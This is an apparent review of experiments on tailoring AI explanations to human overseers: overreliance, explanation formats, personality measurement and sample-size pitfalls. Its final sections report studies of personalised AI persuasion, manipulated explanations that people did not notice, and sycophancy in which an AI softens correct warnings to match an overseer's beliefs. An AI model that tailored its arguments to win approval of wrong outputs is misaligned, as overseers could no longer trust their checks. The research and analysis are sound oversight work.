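Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between the designs people accept and the designs that protect them from the AI's errors. Part of their evidence is that higher ratings for trust and preference went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. That correlation is hard to interpret, because a trusting person will probably accept more errors with any design.

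The results by need for cognition, or how much people enjoy hard thinking, are more relevant to tailoring. People high in this trait preferred the ordinary designs to forcing (3.75 against 3.44), but when the AI was wrong, they picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 29% with forcing. People low in the trait had no significant preference, and improved from 9% to 26% with forcing. If a designer gave the first group the ordinary explanations they prefer and the second group forcing, and the groups were the same size, people would get about 17% of these cases right, compared with 27.5% if everyone had forcing.

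### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) were less pessimistic in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, and that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

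In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, and its explanation highlighted the path to the exit it picked. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, but had no detectable effect on it in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

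The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation by what they would give up for it. In each round, a participant could work with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits, or have an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer with the explanation started at 50 credits and changed with the participant's choices, rising when she turned the explanation down. After five rounds:

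value of the explanation = 100 − final offer

For example, someone whose offer ended at 40 credits was willing to give up 60 for the explanation. On average, people gave up about 19 credits more for the highlighted path than for the written directions, so they preferred the format that also made them less likely to accept a wrong exit. The stakes were tiny, since 19 credits were worth about two cents.

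People may have given up credits to save effort rather than to avoid errors. They gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, even though it hadn't detectably reduced overreliance in either. The two goals coincided in the comparison with written directions because the path that was easiest to follow was also the easiest to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations, in which every wrong answer came with a visible break in a wall. But a language model's rationale can read just as smoothly when its answer is wrong.

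### Explanations that people call helpful

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. To help them check, each person had either the full article, three relevant passages or a language model's explanation.

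People rated the explanation most useful (4.5 out of 5, against 4.3 for the passages and 4.1 for the article), though its lead over the passages wasn't significant. It also made them trust the AI that had extracted the details more (5.4 out of 7, against 4.3 and 4.1). But they caught far fewer errors with it. A rough calculation from the acceptance and accuracy figures suggests they caught about 40% of the wrong details with the explanation, 74% with the article and 81% with the passages.

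Most of this didn't show in overall accuracy, which was 80.8% with the explanation and 85.7% with the article. That difference wasn't significant, because people with the explanation also accepted nearly every correct detail. They were as confident in their judgments as everyone else.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had prompted that AI to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to an answer anyway. An AI prompted to check the answers might have helped more, so the result is mainly a warning about one-sided explanations.

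In their experiment with exam questions, Palod and colleagues compared a one-sided rationale with other explanation formats. After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Answers accepted: helpful / not helpful | Judged correctly: helpful / not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale for the answer | 83.0% | 69.3% / 50.0% | 59.6% / 50.0% |
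| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 59.7% / 50.9% | 64.0% / 50.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.0% | 77.3% / 25.0% | 57.0% / 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 86.7% / 35.6% | 55.8% / 66.7% |

People found the one-sided rationale most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote it afterwards. They also accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other format. They found the full trace least helpful, but their judgments were slightly more accurate overall with it than with the rationale (60.4% against 58.3%).

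When people found the trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. But by a rough calculation from the same data, the AI was right about 55% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 44% of the time when they didn't. So a trace that seemed helpful was only weak evidence that the answer was right, and the gap in acceptance was much larger than that evidence justified. The gap may partly reflect people calling a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer, since they rated the trace after judging the answer.

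When explanations gave arguments for and against an answer, people did better if they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than if they did not (50.9%). Designers would want helpfulness ratings to track performance this way, and the format that produced this result included reasons to reject the answer.

Palod and colleagues go further and conclude that traces and one-sided rationales persuade people without informing them. Their data support this better for the rationale than for the trace. The trace mainly made people accept more right answers, and they judged as many answers correctly with it as with arguments on both sides. The conclusion also depends on the measure. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust", was highest with no explanation (47.3%), compared with 43.9% for the rationale and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. Even the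 11-point gap between the rationale and the two-sided arguments in how often people accepted wrong answers could be due to chance, because each group had only about 100 judgments.

### Law questions and visual puzzles

A language model's explanations can be both popular and useful. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Another 100 did ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with a missing panel to work out. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each task.

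Cohen and her coauthors measured how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they "recovered" when it was wrong, which meant rejecting its answer and choosing the correct one. Here are the main results, with students' ratings of how clear the support was:

| Task | Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Clarity (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
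| Law test | AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | – |
| Law test | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| Law test | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.70 |
| Law test | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.74 |
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 3.50 |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 4.42 |

On the law test, students who saw the model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right. No other group beat the 60% that the AI scored alone. These students also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, although the difference in trust wasn't significant. The support that students rated highest was also the best at helping them catch the AI's errors, but they still failed to correct more than half of them.

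On the puzzles, the recovery rate was lowest with the model's explanations and highest with the probabilities, which students also rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust. As on the law test, the kind of support students liked best seems to be the one they performed best with, but it was a different kind this time. This evidence is weaker than the law-test result because the difference in recovery narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055) and overall accuracy was similar with every kind of AI support.

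Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a spatial one. This is plausible, but the prompts could also explain the results. For the law questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each of the four options and how it related to the argument. For the puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to explain the option it thought best. When the AI picked a wrong answer, students could therefore still read about the right one on a law question, but on a puzzle they read only the case for the AI's choice. This fits the results for one-sided and two-sided arguments on the exam questions. The models and the quality of their explanations also differed, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference mattered.

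### Feeling that one understands

Cohen and colleagues also showed 27 students the AI's puzzle answers and explanations one step at a time. The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy had not improved.

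This is a problem for studies that measure only how people feel. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people looked at seven displays that explain AI predictions, such as a heatmap of a suspected defect on a circuit board. Everyone saw each display with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose sense of understanding grew more also tended to gain more trust.

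Truss and colleagues say the text may have improved people's understanding or only created an illusion of it. Their experiment can't show which, because nobody had to answer questions about the displays or find an error. They recommend adding such tests before anyone uses explanations like these where the stakes are high.

Another reason for caution is that the model was prompted to explain how the display helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy. So the text beside the circuit board included an earlier study's finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether this heatmap is right. The text also raised felt understanding most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points.

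Participants who rated the text explanations as more helpful gained no more felt understanding than the others (a correlation of −0.01). The gains were largest among people who had rarely used such displays, and Truss and colleagues recommend considering users' experience when deciding where to add text. This pattern fits the case for adjusting explanations to people's knowledge, but it would also appear if beginners were simply easier to reassure.

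People may also appreciate an explanation without using it much. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not always read the explanations in detail, though its researchers had assumed they did. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of an AI's advice on shift plans, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at them. But they accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident. They also spent less time looking at the shift plan itself, where an overseer would have to look for a mistake that the explanation left out.

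How often overseers say they use explanations is not a much better guide to whether the explanations help them catch errors. In the claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated explanations of the AI's verdict and of its uncertainty as more helpful than no explanation. They reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% of the time when it was wrong. They may have noticed bad explanations and ignored them, as some participants said they did, or they may have used explanations less in the cases where they most needed to check the AI.

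### Does the task matter more than the person?

Overseers caught more errors with the explanations they liked in the mazes and on the law test, where the most convenient explanation also clearly showed evidence against a wrong answer. This wasn't the case when the method that helped them catch errors took effort, as with cognitive forcing, or when an easy explanation only supported the AI's answer. A designer can't tell from ratings alone which of these situations applies. Students who took the law test rated the model's explanations 4.4 out of 5 for clarity and caught more errors with them than with any other support, while people who checked details about threatened animals rated theirs 4.5 for usefulness and caught the fewest errors with them.

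The task seems to matter more than the person, at least for the individual differences researchers have examined. Whether highlighting reduced overreliance depended on the size of the maze. In the largest mazes, people's need for cognition made no detectable difference to the effect of highlighting. Irons and colleagues found that the kind of support had no significant effect on accuracy when the answer was a single fact, such as a location. When the answer was a list or a summary, people were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation.

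The best format may change for one person within a few minutes, because in Palod and colleagues' experiment it depended on how familiar the problem was. On problems that participants couldn't solve, the full trace (58.9% judged correctly), the summary (57.0%) and the two-sided arguments (56.7%) worked about equally well, and better than no explanation (46.7%). Participants judged 51.2% correctly with the one-sided rationale, which people had rated most helpful overall. The differences are uncertain, but a system that learned someone's favorite format once and kept using it would miss any change in which format works best.

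Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well the same rule for every student would have done on the puzzles. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when the most likely option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise to keep the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students. But it would have corrected only 31.2% of the AI's errors, fewer than the students did, so its higher score came from accepting more right answers. A team that cares most about rare, serious errors might reasonably prefer to let the students decide.

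People may still differ in which explanations help them most. Most of these experiments gave each person one kind of support on one kind of task, so they couldn't show whether someone who does best with probabilities on puzzles also does best with them on legal questions. To learn how much the best format depends on the task and how much on the person, researchers would have to give the same people several formats on several tasks, with known errors in each task.

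Until then, a team would do better to choose formats by planting errors in its own task than by asking overseers what they like. It can still use ratings to choose between formats that help overseers catch about the same number of errors, and to identify formats that people will refuse to use. Buçinca and colleagues worry that people won't adopt cognitive forcing, even if it reduces overreliance. They suggest using it only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would spare overseers most of the annoyance.

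## Can an overseer's needs be measured well enough to act on?

A team that finds that different kinds of overseer need different formats still has to work out which kind each overseer is. In the invented crossover example from the first section, group A (60% of overseers) did 4 points better with diagrams, and group B did 8 points better with text. Overseers caught 74% of errors when everyone got text, and 76.4% when everyone got the better format for their group.

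If every label is wrong, everyone gets their worse format and the team catches only 70.8% of errors. If the system labels each person correctly with probability q, then:

errors caught = 70.8 + 5.6q percent

At q = 0.65, the team catches 74.4%, which is 0.4 points more than when everyone gets text. That gain probably doesn't justify writing a second version. Below q = 0.57, matching does harm.

### How researchers measure traits

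Most experiments on personality and AI explanations use very short questionnaires. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory takes about a minute and has two items for each Big Five trait. For conscientiousness, people rate from 1 to 7 how well "dependable, self-disciplined" and "disorganized, careless" describe them. Bahel and colleagues used it to choose students for their tutoring experiment, taking those who averaged below 5.5, the median in an earlier experiment. A student who scored 5 on both items (after reversing the second) counted as low in conscientiousness, but one more point on either item would have ruled that student out.

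The standard need-for-cognition questionnaire has 18 items. Buçinca and colleagues used four of them in their ingredient-swapping experiment and split people at the median into "low" and "high" groups. The first experiments with alien patients, described in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), also used four, along with a ten-item personality test.

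A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, not from measurement error. Researchers estimate it by checking how closely a person's answers to related items agree, or by giving the same people the test again later. Ellis (2020), in *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams*, worked out how reliability affects the number of students whom an exam puts on the wrong side of the pass mark. If the pass mark is at the average and scores follow a bell curve, then:

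share of people wrongly labeled = arccos(√reliability) / π

A reliability of 0.5 gives 25% wrong labels. The table applies this formula to several questionnaires. The figures for conscientiousness come from *Short Scales for the Assessment of Personality Traits* (Nunes, Limpo and colleagues, 2018), and those for openness come from *Who feels like they belong?*, a study of college students. The German need-for-cognition figures come from *Science vs. Conspiracy Theory about COVID-19*, and the other two rows come from *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018).

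| Trait and test | Items | Reliability from agreement between answers | Reliability from retesting | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, Ten-Item Personality Inventory | 2 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.82 | 14–27% |
| Openness, Big Five Inventory-10 | 2 | 0.22–0.34 | 0.53 | 24–34% |
| Need for cognition, German short test | 4 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 16–28% |
| Need for cognition, short test | 6 | 0.86–0.90 | – | 10–12% |
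| Need for cognition, standard test | 18 | 0.91–0.94 | – | 8–10% |

The two estimates of reliability differ widely for the shortest tests. The first is probably too low, because two items that cover different sides of a trait needn't agree closely. Nunes and colleagues put more weight on retesting and on agreement with longer tests, which was good for conscientiousness (a correlation of 0.74). But retesting can make a test look better than it is, because people may remember their answers or misjudge themselves the same way twice.

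The four English items that Buçinca's group used are probably better than the four German ones. Extrapolating from the six-item test gives them a reliability of roughly 0.80 to 0.86, at which 12% to 15% of labels would be wrong. But Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues note that researchers often pick a few items without formally validating the shortened test. One large replication project used a six-item version with lower reliability and failed to reproduce a classic effect of need for cognition. Other researchers then found the effect using all 18 items.

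Researchers designed these short tests to compare groups, where errors about individuals partly average out, but personalization requires a decision about each person. Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007), in *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, set a required level of certainty, for example that a person would get the correct label in at least 90% of repeated tests, and calculated how many people met it. With tests of up to 15 items, at most half of a group did. Tests with 20 or 40 items were much better. For people close to the cut-off, the label is nearly random.

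Those borderline mistakes may do little harm. If needs change gradually with a trait, people near the middle will do about equally well with either format. However, the median of a sample is an arbitrary place to divide people. Diagrams could stop being better than text anywhere on the scale, and a team of safety inspectors might nearly all score above the median of a group of students.

A more basic problem with learning-style questionnaires is that many people don't fit a single style, as Rogowsky and colleagues found. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes a study in which more than 400 anatomy students took a popular questionnaire, and most turned out to have several styles. Nearly 70% didn't study in the way their results suggested, and those who did got no better marks. A designer who used this questionnaire would have no single format to give most of these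 students.

### A correct label may not predict the right format

These error rates look tolerable at first. Even 27% wrong labels leaves q at 0.73, well above the break-even point of 0.57. But that assumes that everyone with a given trait does better with the same format, and nobody has shown this for any trait. Let r be the chance that the questionnaire labels a person's trait correctly, and v the chance that someone with that trait really does better with the format meant for it. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, then:

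q = rv + (1 − r)(1 − v)

The second term covers people whom the system labels wrongly but who happen to get the right format. Suppose v is 0.7, which would be impressive for a personality trait. A two-item test with r = 0.75 then gives q = 0.60, and the team catches 74.2% of errors. An 18-item test (r = 0.92) raises this to 74.5%. If everyone gets text, the team catches 74.0%.

A longer questionnaire therefore helps only a little. The bigger obstacle is that traits may be poor predictors of which explanation a person needs, and asking more questions about a trait doesn't change that. In the alien experiments, earlier behavior predicted overreliance better than personality did. This is only partial evidence, because *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* acknowledges that its trait scores were probably "noisy estimates", and better tests might have predicted more.

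### What 140 radiologists gained from AI

Professional experience might seem a better guide to an overseer's needs than personality. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested this with 140 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each X-ray, radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. When they had AI help, they saw the AI's probabilities but no explanations. The study treated the average estimate of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer and measured a radiologist's error as the distance from it on a 100-point scale.

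Most of the radiologists read 30 cases with the AI and 30 different ones without it. Another 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without it. Yu and colleagues calculated how much each person's average error fell with AI help, after adjusting for the chance variation that makes people look more different than they are.

The AI's effect varied widely among the radiologists. It reduced one person's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse. When Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists by how much they had actually gained, the top half improved by 0.47 points on average and the bottom half got worse by 0.36.

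Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would gain from three things a hospital might know in advance: whether someone had more than six years of experience, specialized in chest radiology, or had used AI tools before. None of these reliably predicted gains, alone or in combination. The group that the combined model predicted would gain more improved by 0.07 points, while the other group improved by 0.09. Both estimates are uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest real difference. Even so, the model's split was clearly far from the ideal one.

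Skill didn't reliably predict the benefit either. Radiologists who made larger errors without the AI did not consistently gain more from it, and those who were more accurate without it mostly remained more accurate with it.

Yu and colleagues would have found the opposite if they had measured skill and improvement only on the same cases. Measured that way, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit much more from the AI (p < 0.001), but the association disappeared when the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. Someone who has an unlucky run of cases without the AI looks unskilled, then seems to improve with it when her luck returns to normal. A system that adapts to overseers' mistakes could make the same error by switching people to a new explanation after a bad day and attributing their recovery to the explanation.

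The AI's own accuracy was a much better predictor. When its probability was within 20 points of the correct answer, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 readings. The pattern reversed for two of the 15 findings and was unclear on a second measure, how well radiologists separated X-rays with a finding from those without it. The direction of the AI's mistake also mattered. Estimates 20 to 40 points too high made radiologists worse, while estimates 20 to 40 points too low were associated with an improvement.

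Both sides can cite this study. Supporters of personalization can point to the large differences between radiologists, which Yu and colleagues say show "the inadequacy of a one-size-fits-all approach". Supporters of a single explanation can answer that nobody could tell in advance what each radiologist needed, and that improving the AI would help more reliably. They could add that even perfect targeting would have gained little on average. By a rough calculation, giving the AI only to the half who benefited would have cut the average error by 0.24 points, compared with 0.06 for giving it to everyone.

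The second side has the stronger case for what a hospital should do now, because a hospital can't act on differences it can't predict. But the study tested whether to show people an AI's probabilities, not which explanation to show them. The expertise research suggests that experience might still predict who needs background knowledge.

### Measuring a person's response directly

With no good predictor available, Yu and colleagues suggest measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. This avoids guessing from a trait or a job title. The probe questions in Swaroop's experiments have the same advantage, since they measure whether a person accepts wrong answers.

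Small differences between formats take a very long time to measure in one person. Suppose an overseer catches about 75% of errors. A team would need to show her about 1,800 errors in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between text and diagrams. A 20-point difference would take only about 75 errors in each. Direct testing can therefore identify someone whom a format harms badly, but it can't fine-tune the choice for everyone else.

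The conditions of the test also matter. In the first experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people worked four short shifts, alternating between shifts with a timer and shifts without one. A person's overreliance in the first shift predicted their overreliance in the other three if they started with a timer, but there was no detectable relationship among the 41 people who started without one. That group was small, but the result is a reason to test overseers at the pace at which they will work.

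### Why small experiments mislead

Researchers could try to find the crossovers first, and worry about labeling individuals later. This takes far more people than most of them have recruited. Suppose that overseers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two formats within one group, at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs:

people per format = 15.7 × (20 / difference)²

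Detecting a 4-point difference takes about 390 people per format. Detecting group B's 8-point difference in the invented example takes about 100 per format, so the whole experiment would need about 980 people. Even then, each half of the crossover would have an 80% chance of being detected, so the chance of detecting both would be only 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

Wrong labels make this much worse, because each group then includes people who belong in the other. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the 4-point advantage of diagrams in group A shrinks to 1.8 points, and the 8-point advantage of text in group B shrinks to 4. The experiment would then need about 4,600 people.

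The next table shows how far earlier experiments were from these numbers. It uses an assumed standard deviation of 20 points for the scores in every experiment so that the experiments can be compared.

| Experiment | People per group and format | Difference it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Rogowsky and colleagues, reading or listening to a book | 10–11 | 24 points |
| Conati's first tutoring experiment | about 15 with explanations, 8 without | 24 points |
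| Cau and Spano, loan decisions | about 24 | 16 points |
| Swaroop and colleagues, overreliers in the larger 2025 experiment | about 60 | 10 points |

Small experiments miss real differences and exaggerate the ones they find. With 24 people per group and format, an observed difference has to be at least 11 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 4 points, any significant result in the right direction will be nearly three times the true size or more.

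The tutoring row matters because that experiment provided the best evidence that explanations help people with some personalities and harm others. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), an early report of the experiment, describes the result more cautiously than Bahel and colleagues did later. It reports that students low in conscientiousness benefited from explanations and highly conscientious students did not, which is a weaker claim than that explanations harmed the highly conscientious students. The paper also acknowledges that the experiment may have been too small to detect other effects.

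Combining traits makes recruitment even harder. When Bahel and colleagues looked for students low in both conscientiousness and need for cognition, they had to exclude about 70% of potential participants.

Another common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are significant. In the ingredient-swapping experiment, forcing people to think first reduced the share of wrong suggestions they accepted from 77% to 57% among those high in need for cognition, and from 50% to 37% among those low in it. Only the first reduction was significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helped people high in the trait, and suggested that future designs might take the trait into account. But the two reductions differ by only 7 points, and a rough calculation from the published statistics gives that difference a standard error of about 11 points. The results are therefore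 compatible with forcing helping both groups equally.

Researchers need far fewer participants if each person tries both formats. If people's scores with the two formats correlate at 0.5, detecting a 4-point difference within a group takes about 200 people in total instead of 780. But habits may carry over from one format to the next. In the first alien experiment, people who had worked against a timer kept working in much the same way after it was removed, so the researchers gave each person only one condition in their second experiment. Randomizing the order and separating the sessions should help. The 33 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without AI had two weeks between sessions.

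## Does tailoring inform overseers or persuade them?

If a team solved these measurement problems and learned how each overseer responds to different explanations, the AI could use that information to help an overseer judge its outputs, but also to get her to agree with them. If it knows which kinds of facts she finds convincing, it can lead with them whether or not its output is right. Designers who want to base support on an overseer's behavior would want a log of the errors she misses, but the AI could also use that log to predict which errors would get past her.

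An overseer's agreement is worth something only if it depends on the output being right. One way to measure this is:

weight of an acceptance = share of right outputs accepted ÷ share of wrong outputs accepted

At a weight of 1, the overseer accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so her approval is no evidence that an output is right. The numbers in the table are invented and assume an AI that is right 80% of the time.

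| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Weight of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tailoring | 80% | 40% | 72% | 2.0 |
| Tailoring that informs | 95% | 20% | 80% | 4.8 |
| Tailoring that persuades | 88% | 48% | 80% | 1.8 |

Both kinds of tailoring raise overall acceptance from 72% to 80%, so a team that measured only acceptance couldn't tell them apart. But the first kind halves the number of errors that get through, while the second increases it by a fifth.

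### An AI that argues from a person's own circumstances

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the investment-advice experiment from the first section, Rahman, Cowan and Desai tested two kinds of personalization separately. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in stocks before to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, giving them financial figures and a case for and against investing in each. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the companies again.

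For half of the participants, the AI matched its manner to their personality. Independently of this, for half of the participants it fitted its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as age, job, income and household. When it fitted its arguments this way, every reply had to connect a point about the stocks to a fact about the person's life. The evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same for everyone, and the AI's ranking didn't depend on who the participant was.

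Fitting the arguments to the person raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the AI's manner to their personality raised it from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. By a rough calculation from these totals, 27% of people changed their ranking with neither kind of personalization, 43% with matched manner alone, 55% with fitted arguments alone and 63% with both. The experiment doesn't rule out that manner affects whether people reconsider, but there was no sign that it drew them toward the AI's view. On a measure of how many places the stocks moved toward the AI's ranking, with a maximum of 4, people averaged 1.22 with matched manner and 1.25 without it. With fitted arguments, the average rose from 0.98 to 1.48.

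People who received fitted arguments rated the advice as more tailored than everyone else did (5.57 against 3.39 out of 7) and reported feeling more influenced (5.20 against 4.46). But the groups did not detectably differ in how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy they found the AI, or in three other ratings of it. A team that tested this AI with a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the tailoring did nothing.

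The effect looks smaller in participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each company. During the conversation, the gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices grew by 27.6 points in the AI's favor with tailored arguments and by 27.4 points without them. Tailoring seems to have changed how people ranked three close options without making them much keener on the AI's favorite.

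The experiment also can't show whether people made worse decisions. Rahman and colleagues chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order, so they could measure the AI's influence without deciding who was right. A young investor who moves a growing company up her list after the AI mentions how long she has until retirement may have made a better choice for herself. Oversight is usually different. Whether a code change has a security hole doesn't depend on the reviewer's age or income, so an argument from her personal circumstances shouldn't make her more likely to approve it. But she can test the code, which is a defense the investors didn't have.

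*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used a task that did have wrong answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. For some participants, the AI remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of a survey they had filled in. Afterwards, participants picked out plausible uses for a household item from an AI's suggestions, some of which were impossible. Those who had talked to a personalized AI didn't accept detectably more impossible suggestions than the others. In an exploratory analysis, those whose AI had remembered earlier conversations did accept more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027).

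This looks more like informing than persuading, but it's weak evidence about explanations, because knowing about someone's relationships presumably doesn't help an AI explain a new use for a household item. The result is more reassuring about the separate worry that people become careless as they get used to an AI that knows them.

### How much does personalization add to persuasion?

Most experiments on tailored persuasion are about politics. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, most of which were set up to change their minds about a political issue. Some models had information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, gender and party. Without this information, a conversation moved people's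 opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point.

This result and the 24-point rise among the investors differ less than they seem to. Hackenburg measured the average change in opinion, while the 24-point rise is in the share of investors who changed an answer, and a small push can reverse someone's ranking of two options they like almost equally. On the investors' 0-to-100 ratings, which are closer to what Hackenburg measured, personalization also made almost no difference. But an overseer usually has to accept or reject an output, so even a small push could decide the cases where she is unsure.

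*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But Rahman and colleagues describe that experiment as comparing a personalized AI with human debaters. If so, the figure includes everything else that makes an AI a better debater than a person, so it doesn't measure what personalization alone adds.

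Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe a similar problem in work by Lin and colleagues. In three of Lin's experiments, every chatbot had access to the participant's political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included people whose chatbot didn't personalize, and found no significant difference between them and the other participants.

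Yazan and colleagues' own experiment is closer to oversight, because the AI argued against expert advice on a subject that was new to the participants. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside the money that experts recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. An AI then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some people, it explained the same arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. When the AI's tone was neutral, these analogies made it less persuasive, and people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. When the AI was also warm, with praise and emojis, the analogies no longer made it less persuasive, but this version was still no more persuasive than the plain one.

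None of this detectably changed what people decided. With every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the AI. An untailored explanation can be very persuasive, so giving everyone the same one doesn't remove the risk. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when prompted to supply facts and evidence, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A long rationale full of factual claims, some of them false, can mislead an overseer even if it isn't tailored to her.

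Personalization can also backfire when the profile is wrong. In two experiments on donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones both times, while correctly personalized messages beat generic ones only once.

Li and Yin (2024) found that altering explanations using a model of human behavior could improve or worsen people's decisions, and that people mostly didn't notice the alterations (*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*).

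### When the AI knows what the overseer thinks

Tailoring can also fail in the opposite direction, when the AI shifts toward the overseer's view, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a programmer believes that an earlier step in her code already rejects suspicious file names. If the AI knows she believes this, it might soften a correct warning about those names, and she would approve a dangerous change because the AI had agreed with her.

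In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how often models agree when they should object. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and sent them to 14 models. Each message contained a claim labelled as, for example, false, disputed or impossible to verify, and a grading model used the label to judge whether agreeing was appropriate. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.97. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the match between the profile and the user caused the increase, not the extra text.

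How users expressed themselves also made a large difference. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. An AI that remembers an overseer as disliking contradiction could therefore be particularly bad at warning them.

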